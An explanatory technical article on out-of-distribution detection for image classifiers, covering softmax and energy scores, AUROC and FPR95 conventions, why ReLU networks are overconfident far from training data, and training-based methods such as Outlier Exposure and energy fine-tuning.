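# Out-of-distribution detection: what training-based detectors cost and why training-free detectors make poor use of the training data

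## What an OOD detector does and what each kind needs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs that come from outside its training distribution. Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier must assign every input to one of the classes it was trained on, so a network trained on cats and dogs will label a photograph of a house as a cat or a dog, often with high confidence. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and gives each input a score. If the score falls below a threshold, the system withholds the classifier's answer and passes the input to a person or a cautious default. The standard example of where this matters is a diagnostic model given a case of a disease that was not in its training set.

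Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). Where the distribution ends is partly a matter of choice. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, counts foxes, houses, and dogs of breeds missing from the training set as OOD for the cat-and-dog classifier. The standard image benchmarks use a narrower definition, in which an input is OOD if it belongs to none of the known classes. Under that definition, a detector that flags a blurred dog or a dog of a new breed has made a mistake, because the input is still a dog.

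### One image, from pixels to flag

Take a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, and show it a photograph of a house number. The network's layers turn the image $x$ into a feature vector $h(x)$, the numbers in the last hidden layer. A final linear step turns the features into one raw score per class, the logits:

$$f(x) = W^\top h(x) + b$$

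Here $W$ and $b$ are weights that the network learned in training. The softmax function then converts the $K$ logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the largest of them is the softmax confidence:

$$S_{\text{softmax}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

None of the ten classes fits a house number, but the probabilities still have to add up to one, so some class gets the largest share. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the largest probability as a detection score. They found that it is misleading on its own as a measure of confidence, but that it tends to be lower for OOD inputs than for correctly classified ones, which is the only difference a detector needs.

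The main alternative computed from the same logits is the energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}$$

(Strictly, they define the energy as the negative of this and then flip the sign, so that ID inputs get the higher scores, as is conventional. Papers differ on the sign, and it is worth checking before comparing code.) The two scores are close relatives. Taking the logarithm of the softmax confidence gives

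$$\log S_{\text{softmax}}(x) = \max_i f_i(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

so softmax confidence measures only how far the top logit stands above the rest, and the overall height of the logits cancels out. Suppose a three-class network gives one image the logits 10, 2 and 1 and another the logits 5, −3 and −4. The softmax confidence is 0.9995 for both. The energy scores are about 10 and 5. If the network tends to produce larger logits for familiar inputs, the energy score keeps that information and softmax confidence discards it.

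Liu and colleagues show the effect on two real images, one from CIFAR-10 and one of a house number. The CIFAR-10 image had a softmax confidence of 1.0 and an energy score of 11.19, while the house number had 0.99 and 7.11. An energy threshold of 9 would separate the two, but a softmax threshold would have to fall between 0.99 and 1.0. They chose the pair to illustrate the mechanism, so it doesn't show how often the energy score helps.

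The system compares the score with a threshold $\lambda$, accepting the input if $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and flagging it otherwise. Practitioners usually set $\lambda$ by scoring ID images that the network did not train on and choosing the value that accepts 95% of them. With 1,000 such images, this is the 51st-lowest score. This step needs no OOD samples. It also fixes the false-alarm rate in advance, since the system will flag about 5% of normal inputs however good the detector is.

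### Near and far

Researchers call inputs that closely resemble the known classes near-OOD, and inputs that plainly differ from them far-OOD. For a network trained to classify animals and vehicles, a house number is far-OOD and easy to detect, while a pickup truck is near-OOD and hard to detect because it resembles the class "truck". The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) defines near-OOD images as those that differ from the ID images only in class, and far-OOD images as those that also differ obviously in style or domain.

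Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), separates near-OOD from far-OOD data in two ways. For CIFAR-10, the split is by content. The near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two other collections of everyday objects, and the far-OOD images are digits, textures and scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes were too varied for the researchers to split the OOD data by eye, so they sorted the datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. The finding that near-OOD images are harder to detect than far-OOD images on ImageNet is therefore partly true by construction.

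Far-OOD images are not always easy to detect either, because images that look more different to a person may not get scores that are easier to separate. When Zhang and colleagues tested softmax confidence on a network trained on CIFAR-100, it separated far-OOD images slightly worse than near-OOD ones (77.8% against 80.3% on the AUROC measure, explained next).

### Two metrics, and a trap in one of them

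AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Suppose three ID images score 9, 7 and 6 and two OOD images score 8 and 4. The ID image scores higher in four of the six ID–OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 67%. A detector that guesses gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, and Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that it is the same whichever group is called "positive".

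FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts at the single threshold where it accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Liu and colleagues use it in this sense.

Unlike AUROC, FPR95 depends on which group is positive. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) counts OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to flag 95% of OOD inputs. The two versions can differ widely. Suppose that, of 100 OOD inputs, 90 score below every ID input and 10 score above every ID input. The usual definition, which counts ID inputs as positive, gives an FPR95 of 10%. Under the reversed definition, the detector has to flag 95 of the 100 OOD inputs, which pushes the threshold above every ID input and gives an FPR95 of 100%.

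For softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues report an FPR95 of 34.9% and Liu and colleagues report 51.0%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because they measure different errors and use different OOD test sets. Interpreting an FPR95 figure requires knowing which class its source treats as positive. The reversed convention, which treats OOD as positive, remained in use after 2018. Zhang and colleagues follow it, as does *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026). It is also worth checking the convention in any software library used to compute results, since pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* also maps OOD inputs to the positive class.

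### What a flag is worth

Neither metric tells the person who reviews the flags how many of them will be right. That depends on how common OOD inputs are.

Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 100 of them are OOD. The detector has an FPR95 of 26% in the usual sense, and its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. It flags 74 of the 100 OOD inputs. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 normal ones, which is 495. Of 569 flags, 74 are right, or about 13%. In general, if $p$ is the share of OOD inputs, $d$ the share of them that the detector catches and $a$ the share of normal inputs it flags by mistake, the share of flags that are right (the precision) is

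$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,a}$$

A better score hardly helps at this threshold. A detector that caught all 100 OOD inputs would still raise the 495 false alarms, and its precision would be 17%. Changing the threshold to accept 99% of normal inputs cuts the false alarms to 99, but the detector then misses more OOD inputs. FPR95 doesn't show how many more, because it describes only one point on the curve.

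The problem is hard to see in test sets because they contain so many OOD inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues test with one OOD input for every five normal ones, and at that ratio about 75% of the example detector's flags would be correct. In clinical work, however, OOD inputs are rare, according to *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical-imaging benchmarks. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) shows the same effect outside OOD detection. It follows one detector across three pools of data. Precision averaged 95.5% in the two pools where the detector's target was common, but fell to 18.3% in the third, where about one item in ten was a true case. Frequent false alarms waste reviewers' effort, and reviewers who see mostly false alarms also start to ignore the real ones.

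### Four things a detector may ask for

Every detector needs some held-out ID data to set its threshold. Detectors differ in which of four other resources they use, and someone choosing a detector usually lacks at least one of them.

Some detectors need training compute because they work only if the classifier is trained, or trained further, with an objective designed to help detection. The amount ranges from a few extra passes over the data to a complete new training run.

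Auxiliary outliers are samples from outside the known classes, used during training as substitutes for the unknown inputs the network will receive later. Outlier Exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes for these samples. For their CIFAR classifiers, they drew the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing the images that also appear in CIFAR.

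Some detectors use information from the training set even after the classifier has been trained. A nearest-neighbour detector stores feature vectors of training images and scores a new input by its distance to the closest ones. Others store only a summary, such as the mean feature vector of each class, the covariances or the average activations. The training-data prior is whatever the training set contributes to scoring in this way. Someone who downloads a trained classifier may not have access to it.

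OOD validation data are OOD samples used only to choose a detector's settings, such as how many neighbours to compare with, and never to train the network. For their CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 Tiny ImageNet pictures from classes that do not occur in the test data.

| Detector | Extra training | Auxiliary outliers | Training data for scoring | OOD validation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
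| Softmax confidence | no | no | no | no |
| Energy score | no | no | no | no |
| Nearest neighbours | no | no | yes, stored features | optional |
| LogitNorm (normalises the logits during training) | yes | no | no | optional |
| Outlier Exposure | yes | yes | no | yes, to weight the outlier term |

A *training-based* detector, like the last two in the table, needs a classifier trained or fine-tuned with an objective meant to help detection. A *training-free* or *post-hoc* detector computes its score from a finished classifier without further training. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same distinction, based on whether the user may modify or retrain the model.

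A "training-free" detector requires no further training of the network, but it may still use the entire training set. Papers also differ on whether post-hoc detectors may use OOD samples. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) rules them out for calibration, whereas Zhang and colleagues allow post-hoc detectors' settings to be tuned on OOD validation data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) divides post-hoc detectors into calibration-time methods, which compute statistics from training data before the detector goes into use, and inference-time methods, which work from the model's outputs and activations when an input arrives. Softmax confidence and the energy score are inference-time methods.

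In *Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024) write that training-based detectors "require expensive training cost and rely on OOD samples which are not always available", and that most training-free methods cannot make efficient use of the prior information in the training data. They then introduce their own method, which uses statistics from the training set to prune a trained network. Their claims are worth checking because they describe the gap this method would fill, although that doesn't suggest the claims are false.

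Both halves of the claim look too broad as worded. Of the fourteen training-based methods in the main comparison by Zhang and colleagues, ten use no collected outliers, and Chen and colleagues themselves mention methods that synthesise virtual ones. Gupta and colleagues list fourteen training-free (post-hoc) detectors, of which seven are purely inference-time, four are calibration-time and three combine the two, so half of them use some data beforehand. Only their detection results can show whether they use it efficiently.

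## Why classifiers are confident about unknown inputs, and how to check

Ordinary training gives a classifier no reason to be unsure about unknown inputs. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability $p_y$ that the network assigns to the correct class $y$ of each training image:

$$L = -\log p_y$$

The training loss measures only how well the network separates the known classes. Two networks can therefore have the same loss on every training image and still make quite different predictions for an image from outside those classes, such as a photo of a house number.

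The loss also rewards large logits. Suppose a three-class network gives an image the logits 2, 1 and 0, which make the softmax confidence 67%. Multiplying the logits by five gives 10, 5 and 0, and raises the confidence to 99%. The order of the classes is the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but if the top class is correct, the loss falls from 0.41 to 0.007. If the second class is correct, the loss rises from 1.4 to 5.0. This penalty for confident mistakes normally limits the size of the logits, but it disappears once the network classifies every training image correctly. *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* (2020) describes how training can then still push the loss towards zero by scaling up the logits, so that confidence approaches 100% on test images as well as training images.

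An unknown image passes through the same enlarged weights, so even a modest lead for one of the known classes can become near-certainty.

### Far from the training data

The problem is provable for ReLU networks, a large family whose units compute $\max(0, t)$, passing positive values on and replacing negative ones with zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed that the confidence of these networks approaches 100% as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction.

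The proof uses the fact that each of these units is either on or off for any given input. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed constants, so the logits are an affine function of the input, $f(x) = Vx + a$. A network has finitely many units, so it has finitely many patterns, which divide the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$. The regions are also convex, so a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it.

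Now take an input $x$ and scale it by a growing factor $\alpha$. The points $\alpha x$ form a ray from the origin. The ray can't leave a convex region and come back to it later, and it has only finitely many regions to pass through, so it must eventually enter one and stay there. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Softmax confidence depends only on these leads, so it tends to 100%.

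Suppose the values of $v_k \cdot x$ are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the constants are zero. At $\alpha = 10$ the logits are 3, 2 and 1, and the confidence is 67%. At $\alpha = 50$, five times further out, the logits are five times larger (15, 10 and 5), and the confidence is 99%. The theorem's only condition is that no two rows of $V$ are identical, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it.

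The theorem doesn't prove that a classifier will be confident about a photograph of an unknown object, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which a scaled-up image soon exceeds. The theorem also doesn't cover near-OOD inputs such as the pickup truck, which are not far away in this sense.

To test how far out the effect begins, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for one trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Most of the scaled images were no longer valid, but after the researchers projected them back into the valid range, each of the four networks they tested still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them. In practice, the construction can therefore produce valid images that receive high confidence, although the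 theorem doesn't guarantee this and the images are still noise.

Confidence also depends on the network's architecture. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values separately for each input, keeps the logits bounded. Confidence then can't come arbitrarily close to 100%. Batch normalisation gives no such bound, because it controls the logits only for data like the training set. Bounded logits still allow high confidence, though. In a ten-class network, a logit 10 higher than each of the others gives 99.96% confidence.

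### Why rescaling and rejecting leave the effect in place

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax, which makes the probabilities more even. It can help considerably on ordinary images. Liang, Li and Srikant combined it with a small change to the input in a detector called ODIN. They report in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) that ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. But dividing by $T$ can't stop the largest logit's lead over the others from growing without limit along the ray. With $T = 1{,}000$, the lead has to be 1,000 times larger to produce the same confidence, and it eventually becomes that large farther along the ray.

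A reject option fails for a similar reason. A system that rejects low-confidence inputs accepts those far from the training data because their confidence is high. If the network has a trained "none of these" class, that class's logit is one more affine function in the last region, and nothing ensures that it is the largest. Rashid and colleagues tested such a class on random noise scaled up 10,000 times. Over five training runs, the average FPR95 was 20% for CIFAR-10 and 80% for SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The error bars are consistent with each run rejecting either all of the noise or none of it. Whether the reject class works far from the data seems to depend on chance differences between training runs.

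Radial-basis-function (RBF) networks do not have the problem. Their logits are sums of terms that fade with distance from the training points $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} \alpha_{kl} \, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Far from every training point all the terms approach zero, the logits become equal and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability of about $1/K$. Hein and colleagues also calculated how far is far enough. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training point, and let $A$ be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ if

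$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log \frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}$$

With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 100$, any input more than about 2.6 units from the training data gets a probability between 9% and 11% for each class. Hein and colleagues called achieving something similar with ordinary neural networks a very important open problem.

Rashid and colleagues later found a construction that solves part of this problem. Their method, PreLoad, adds an extra class for unknown inputs and computes its logit from the squares of the features $h(x)$:

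$$f_{K+1}(x) = w \cdot h(x)^2 + b, \qquad \text{with every weight in } w \text{ positive}$$

The extra class's logit grows with the square of the features, so it must eventually overtake the other logits, which grow in proportion to the features. With a single feature $h$, an ordinary logit of $3h$ and an extra logit of $0.01h^2 - 5$, the extra logit is larger once $h$ exceeds about 302. Rashid and colleagues prove that adding this class prevents the probability of any known class from approaching 100% far from the data. They also prove that in a ReLU network the extra class eventually becomes the most probable in almost every direction away from the data.

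On the scaled-up noise, PreLoad's FPR95 was 0% for all five training sets, compared with 99.4% or more for standard networks. Outlier Exposure still accepted all of the noise on CIFAR-10. The guarantee matters less for realistic images. Like Outlier Exposure, PreLoad trains on auxiliary outliers (300,000 of them). Its FPR95 averaged 6.0% on six ordinary OOD test sets for CIFAR-10, while the plain reject class, trained on the same outliers without the squared features, averaged 5.7%. The good result on realistic images therefore seems to come from the outliers, and the squared features seem to explain the result on inputs far from the training data.

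### Confidence on ordinary foreign images

Someone choosing a detector will usually care more about realistic images from outside the training distribution than about inputs extremely far from the training data. Hein and colleagues measured softmax confidence on several datasets that their networks had not been trained on. They trained the networks in the ordinary way with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that by itself reduces overconfidence.

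| Network trained on | Images tested | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST test images | 99.1% | – |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 82.1% | 88.3% |
| MNIST | Grey CIFAR-10 images | 49.2% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 images | 76.4% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 82.7% |
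| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 test images | 75.1% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 57.0% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 images | 56.0% | 71.8% |

An average confidence of 80% on house numbers makes no sense as a probability, since none of them belongs to a CIFAR-10 class. But it is still 15 points below the average for real CIFAR-10 images, and that difference makes detection possible. The CIFAR-10 network was more confident about noise than about photographs of unknown objects, so strange-looking inputs don't always get low confidence.

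The researchers also searched the neighbourhood of noise images for versions with the highest confidence. All four networks gave these images 100% confidence, and AUROC fell below 4%, which means softmax confidence ranked nearly every ID image below the noise.

Hendrycks and Gimpel had also found that softmax confidence was misleading as a number but useful for ranking inputs. Their MNIST network gave random Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%, yet AUROC was 90%, because real digits usually scored even higher. Confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%, and a film-review classifier reached the same AUROC in separating film reviews from product reviews. Results were much weaker when the foreign data resembled the training data. A network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text was 93% confident on average about text from weblogs,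 and AUROC was only 61%. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) described the softmax baseline as not easy to beat.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues give a possible reason why the signal exists. They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on inputs increasingly unlike the training data, such as noisier photographs, sketches of known objects or reviews by new users. As the difference grew, the outputs tended to drift towards the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer is each class's share of the training set, which is 10% each if there are ten equally common classes.

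Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the size of the features. The weights of a trained network respond mainly to a few directions that matter for the training data. Unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's constant terms mostly determine the output. Those constants were close to the training-set averages.

This result is compatible with the theorem about ReLU networks because the two concern different inputs. Scaling an input up eventually makes the features larger, whereas blurring or redrawing it often makes them smaller. Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Images altered to fool an MNIST classifier produced larger features and moved the outputs away from the averages. Speckled noise on photographs of faces had the same effect in a network that estimates age, and the researchers suspect that the network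 treated the uneven texture as wrinkles. Most of their tests used altered versions of known classes, so the results are only indirect evidence about unknown classes.

### Do surplus parameters cause it?

Chen and colleagues instead argue, as part of their case for pruning, that modern networks have redundant parameters and neurons "which consequently result in overconfident predictions". They support this causal claim only with citations and an analogy to regularisation. Pruning makes the weights smaller overall, as regularisation does, and regularisation reduces overfitting.

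Some evidence supports the claim on familiar inputs. A network with enough parameters can fit every training label, and after that it can lower its training loss only by making the logits larger. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks were more overconfident even when they were more accurate. One of their networks had an average confidence of 87% on CIFAR-100 but an accuracy of 72%. These results cover only ID images, so they don't show how confident the networks are on unknown ones.

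Classifiers can be overconfident even on ID data and without surplus parameters. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved that logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, is overconfident even when the data fit its assumptions perfectly and there are far more training samples than parameters. The excess confidence is roughly proportional to $d/n$, the number of parameters divided by the number of samples, so using fewer parameters would reduce it but not remove it. They also constructed a classifier that is underconfident at some probability levels, which shows that overconfidence is not inevitable.

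The most direct test on OOD data is in *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection* by Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues (2024), who varied the width of four kinds of network and measured how well post-hoc detectors separated CIFAR-10 from other datasets. As the networks grew, detection generally got worse until near the width at which a network is just large enough to fit its training labels, and then improved again. If surplus parameters were the main problem, detection should have kept getting worse.

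Whether the widest networks detected OOD inputs better than the best small ones depended on the architecture. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the AUROC of softmax confidence rose from 71.2% to 75.4% for ResNet-18, a standard image network, but fell from 74.3% to 72.7% for a plain convolutional network. With the energy score and photographs of scenes as the OOD data, the convolutional network's AUROC fell from 68.1% to 59.7%. The explanation of Chen and colleagues therefore fits some cases but doesn't hold in general. In these experiments, 20% of the training images were deliberately mislabelled to make the effect of size visible, so the pattern may be weaker with clean labels.

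A network could be overconfident everywhere and still have a good AUROC. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) compares confidence values directly, using ImageNet-O, a set of unknown-class images chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers. The ResNets were more confident about these images than about normal ones. But larger ResNets were less confident about the ImageNet-O images and more confident about normal ones than smaller ResNets were, which is the opposite of what the surplus-parameter explanation predicts.

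Training matters independently of size. *One Model, Many Behaviors* compares 54 versions of a single architecture, so the differences between them can't come from the number of parameters. Surplus parameters may contribute to overconfidence on unknown inputs in some networks, but the claim that they are a general cause remains unproven. Pruning could still improve detection for other reasons.

### Checking a classifier

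These results vary so much between networks and datasets that you can only know how a particular classifier behaves by testing it. The test needs no retraining and takes one pass through the network per image.

1. **Score held-out ID images.** Take at least 1,000 images that the network did not train on and record the softmax confidence of each. Check the accuracy at the same time, since a mistake in preparing the images can make normal data look foreign.
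2. **Collect several kinds of foreign data.** Include classes that resemble the known ones, images of quite different subjects, and both raw and smoothed noise. Add whatever the system might receive by accident, such as a scan of the wrong body part. Remove any image that shows a known class. Hein and colleagues did this when they tested their CIFAR-10 network on ImageNet images.
3. **Prepare all images in the same way.** If the foreign images arrive at a different resolution or with different compression, the network may react to that instead of the content.
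4. **Plot one histogram of confidence for each dataset, on the same axis.** Most values will crowd together near 100%, so plot the logarithm of one minus the confidence. Compute it from the logits in double precision, because ordinary precision rounds the highest values to exactly 1 and creates ties.
5. **Mark the threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images.** For each foreign dataset, record the share of images above it. Keep the results separate, because an average can hide one dataset that the detector misses completely.

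The histograms are necessary because datasets with the same average confidence can have very different distributions. For example, two foreign datasets have a mean confidence of 75% if every image in the first gets 75%, while half the images in the second get 100% and the other half get 50%. A detector that flags images below 90% confidence would catch all of the first dataset but only half of the second. Sample size also affects how precise the results are. If the detector accepts 20% of 1,000 foreign images, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17.5% to 22.5%.

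If the foreign histograms lie clearly below the ID histogram, softmax confidence may be good enough as a detection score, even if the foreign images average 80% confidence, but it shouldn't be shown to users as the probability that a prediction is correct. If only the near-OOD histogram overlaps with the ID histogram, the network has trouble telling similar classes apart, and better results on noise will not fix that. If noise scores as high as normal images, the network needs a detector that doesn't rely on softmax confidence alone.

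Repeating the test with values multiplied by 10, 100 and 1,000 is useful for inputs without a natural maximum, such as sensor readings or laboratory values. The ReLU theorem applies directly to such data, and entering a value in the wrong unit can produce inputs this large.

Good results on randomly sampled noise are weak evidence of how a network will handle noise chosen to make it confident. Hein and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about noise, and its average confidence on new noise images was 10%, the lowest possible for ten classes. When they searched near those images for ones that made the network more confident, its average confidence was 98.5%.

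### Two ways to correct it

One remedy is to add a loss term that constrains the network's outputs on inputs far from the training data. The network just described learned this way, with noise making up half of each training batch and the added term penalising confident answers on it. Its classification error stayed at 8.87%. Its average confidence on house numbers fell from 80.0% to 32.7%, although it had never trained on them. On CIFAR-100 images, which resemble the known classes more closely, average confidence barely changed, from 76.4% to 76.1%.

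Hein and colleagues also trained a version on the most confident noise they could find near each noise image. Its confidence after the search averaged only 11.2%. The training moved the region of high confidence further away on CIFAR-10, where the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3, but not on CIFAR-100, where it stayed at 9.9. It did not remove the region on either dataset.

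The other remedy leaves the classifier unchanged and uses the training data when scoring inputs. RBF networks avoid high confidence far from the training data because their logits depend on the distance to training points, and a separate detector can use the same principle. One method that Rashid and colleagues tested fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training images' feature vectors, then flags inputs whose features are improbable under it. It rejected all of the scaled-up noise when applied to a standard network. On realistic OOD images for CIFAR-10, its FPR95 was 38.0%, better than softmax confidence at 51.1% but much worse than PreLoad, which was trained with 300,000 outliers, at 6.0%.

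## Training with collected outliers

PreLoad trains on auxiliary outliers, an idea that predates it. The standard form is Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018. They hoped that a classifier trained to give uncertain predictions on a large, varied set of outliers would also do so on other unknown images.

### The Outlier Exposure procedure

The procedure starts from a classifier that has finished ordinary training. Fine-tuning then continues for ten epochs (passes through the training data) on two streams of images, ID images with labels and outliers without. For an ID image $x$ of class $y$ and an outlier $x'$, the loss is

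$$L = -\log p_y(x) \;+\; \lambda \left( -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p_i(x') \right)$$

The first part is the ordinary cross-entropy. The second is lowest when the network gives an outlier the same probability, $1/K$, for every class. With ten classes, its minimum is 2.30. If the network gives 91% to one class and 1% to each of the others, the second part is 4.15.

The derivative of the second part with respect to the logit of class $i$ is $p_i - 1/K$, so training lowers the logit of any class whose probability is above $1/K$ and raises the logit of any class whose probability is below it. In the example, training lowers the top logit in proportion to 0.81 and raises each of the other nine in proportion to 0.09.

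Hendrycks and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. They chose these values early on, using OOD validation data separate from the test data, to keep classification accuracy nearly unchanged. Text classifiers needed only two epochs of fine-tuning. Detection still compares softmax confidence with a threshold, but it needs a new threshold because fine-tuning also changes the scores of ID images.

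The results below date from 2018 and use the reversed definition of FPR95 (ID images wrongly flagged).

| Known classes | Outliers | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 80 Million Tiny Images | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
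| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet-22K | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

ImageNet-22K is a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, from which the researchers removed the 1,000 standard ones. The test data and the outliers came from different collections, so the networks did not improve simply by recognising a dataset they had trained on. For instance, the SVHN network was trained with only natural photographs as outliers but became better at flagging emojis and letters from street signs.

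### The energy-margin version

Adding the same number to every logit changes neither part of the Outlier Exposure loss. The loss therefore evens out the probabilities of outliers without directly controlling how high their logits are, and the energy score depends on that height. Liu and colleagues fine-tune the energy score itself. Their loss for CIFAR-10 is

$$L = -\log p_y(x) + 0.1 \left[ \max(0,\; 23 - S_{\text{energy}}(x))^2 + \max(0,\; S_{\text{energy}}(x') - 5)^2 \right]$$

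The loss penalises ID images that score below 23 and outliers that score above 5. Take the CIFAR-10 image mentioned earlier, with an energy score of 11.19. Its penalty before weighting would be $(23 - 11.19)^2$, or about 139. An outlier with the house number's score of 7.11 would cost only about 4.5. Once a score is on the right side of its margin, the penalty is zero. For CIFAR-100, the best margins were 27 and 5. (Anyone implementing the method should take the margins from the paper's appendix, because its main text lists the two sets of candidate values the wrong way round.)

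Energy fine-tuning reduced the average FPR95 (as usually defined) on six test sets from 33.0% to 3.3% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 47.6% for CIFAR-100. Outlier Exposure reached 8.5% and 58.1% in the same experiments. With energy fine-tuning, classification error fell from 5.2% to 4.9% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 24.0% to 24.6% on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning took about six minutes on one graphics processor. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

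The averages also hide large differences between test sets. On two of the six, both collections of scene photographs, the CIFAR-100 network with energy fine-tuning still accepted about two-thirds of the OOD images. The Mahalanobis detector, which scores an input by its distance from the class means in feature space, accepted 21% and 26% of them. On Places365, a third scene collection, energy fine-tuning did better, accepting 51% of the OOD images compared with 89% for the Mahalanobis detector.

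### What ID data alone cannot settle

Collecting outliers is a nuisance, and it would be unnecessary if a detector could learn everything it needs from ID data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) use learning theory to study whether this is possible. Their learner sees only ID samples, and they consider how it performs over a set of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions. Detection is learnable over that set if the learner's expected error approaches the lowest that its family of detectors can achieve as the training set grows. This must hold for every pair in the set, at a rate guaranteed in advance.

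If every pair is possible, detection is not learnable, because the two distributions may overlap. Whether to flag an input that occurs in both depends on which distribution produces it more often, and ID samples contain no information about how often it occurs in the other. Fang and colleagues express the problem as a condition that any learnable case must satisfy. For every share $\alpha$ of OOD inputs,

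$$\min R_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\min R_{\text{in}} + \alpha\,\min R_{\text{out}}$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ are a detector's error rates on ID and OOD inputs, $R_\alpha$ is its error rate on the mixture, and each minimum is over all the detectors in the family. (Strictly, these are infima.) A detector that accepts everything makes no errors on ID inputs, and one that flags everything makes none on OOD inputs, so both minima on the right can be zero. With overlap, no single detector achieves both at once, and the left side is larger than zero.

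Ruling out overlap isn't enough. Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable over the set of all non-overlapping pairs if three conditions hold:

- For every possible input, the family contains a detector that flags it.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept.
- The family has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly it can divide points into two groups.

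Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. This normally guarantees that ordinary supervised learning is possible, but it doesn't guarantee that out-of-distribution detection can be learned.

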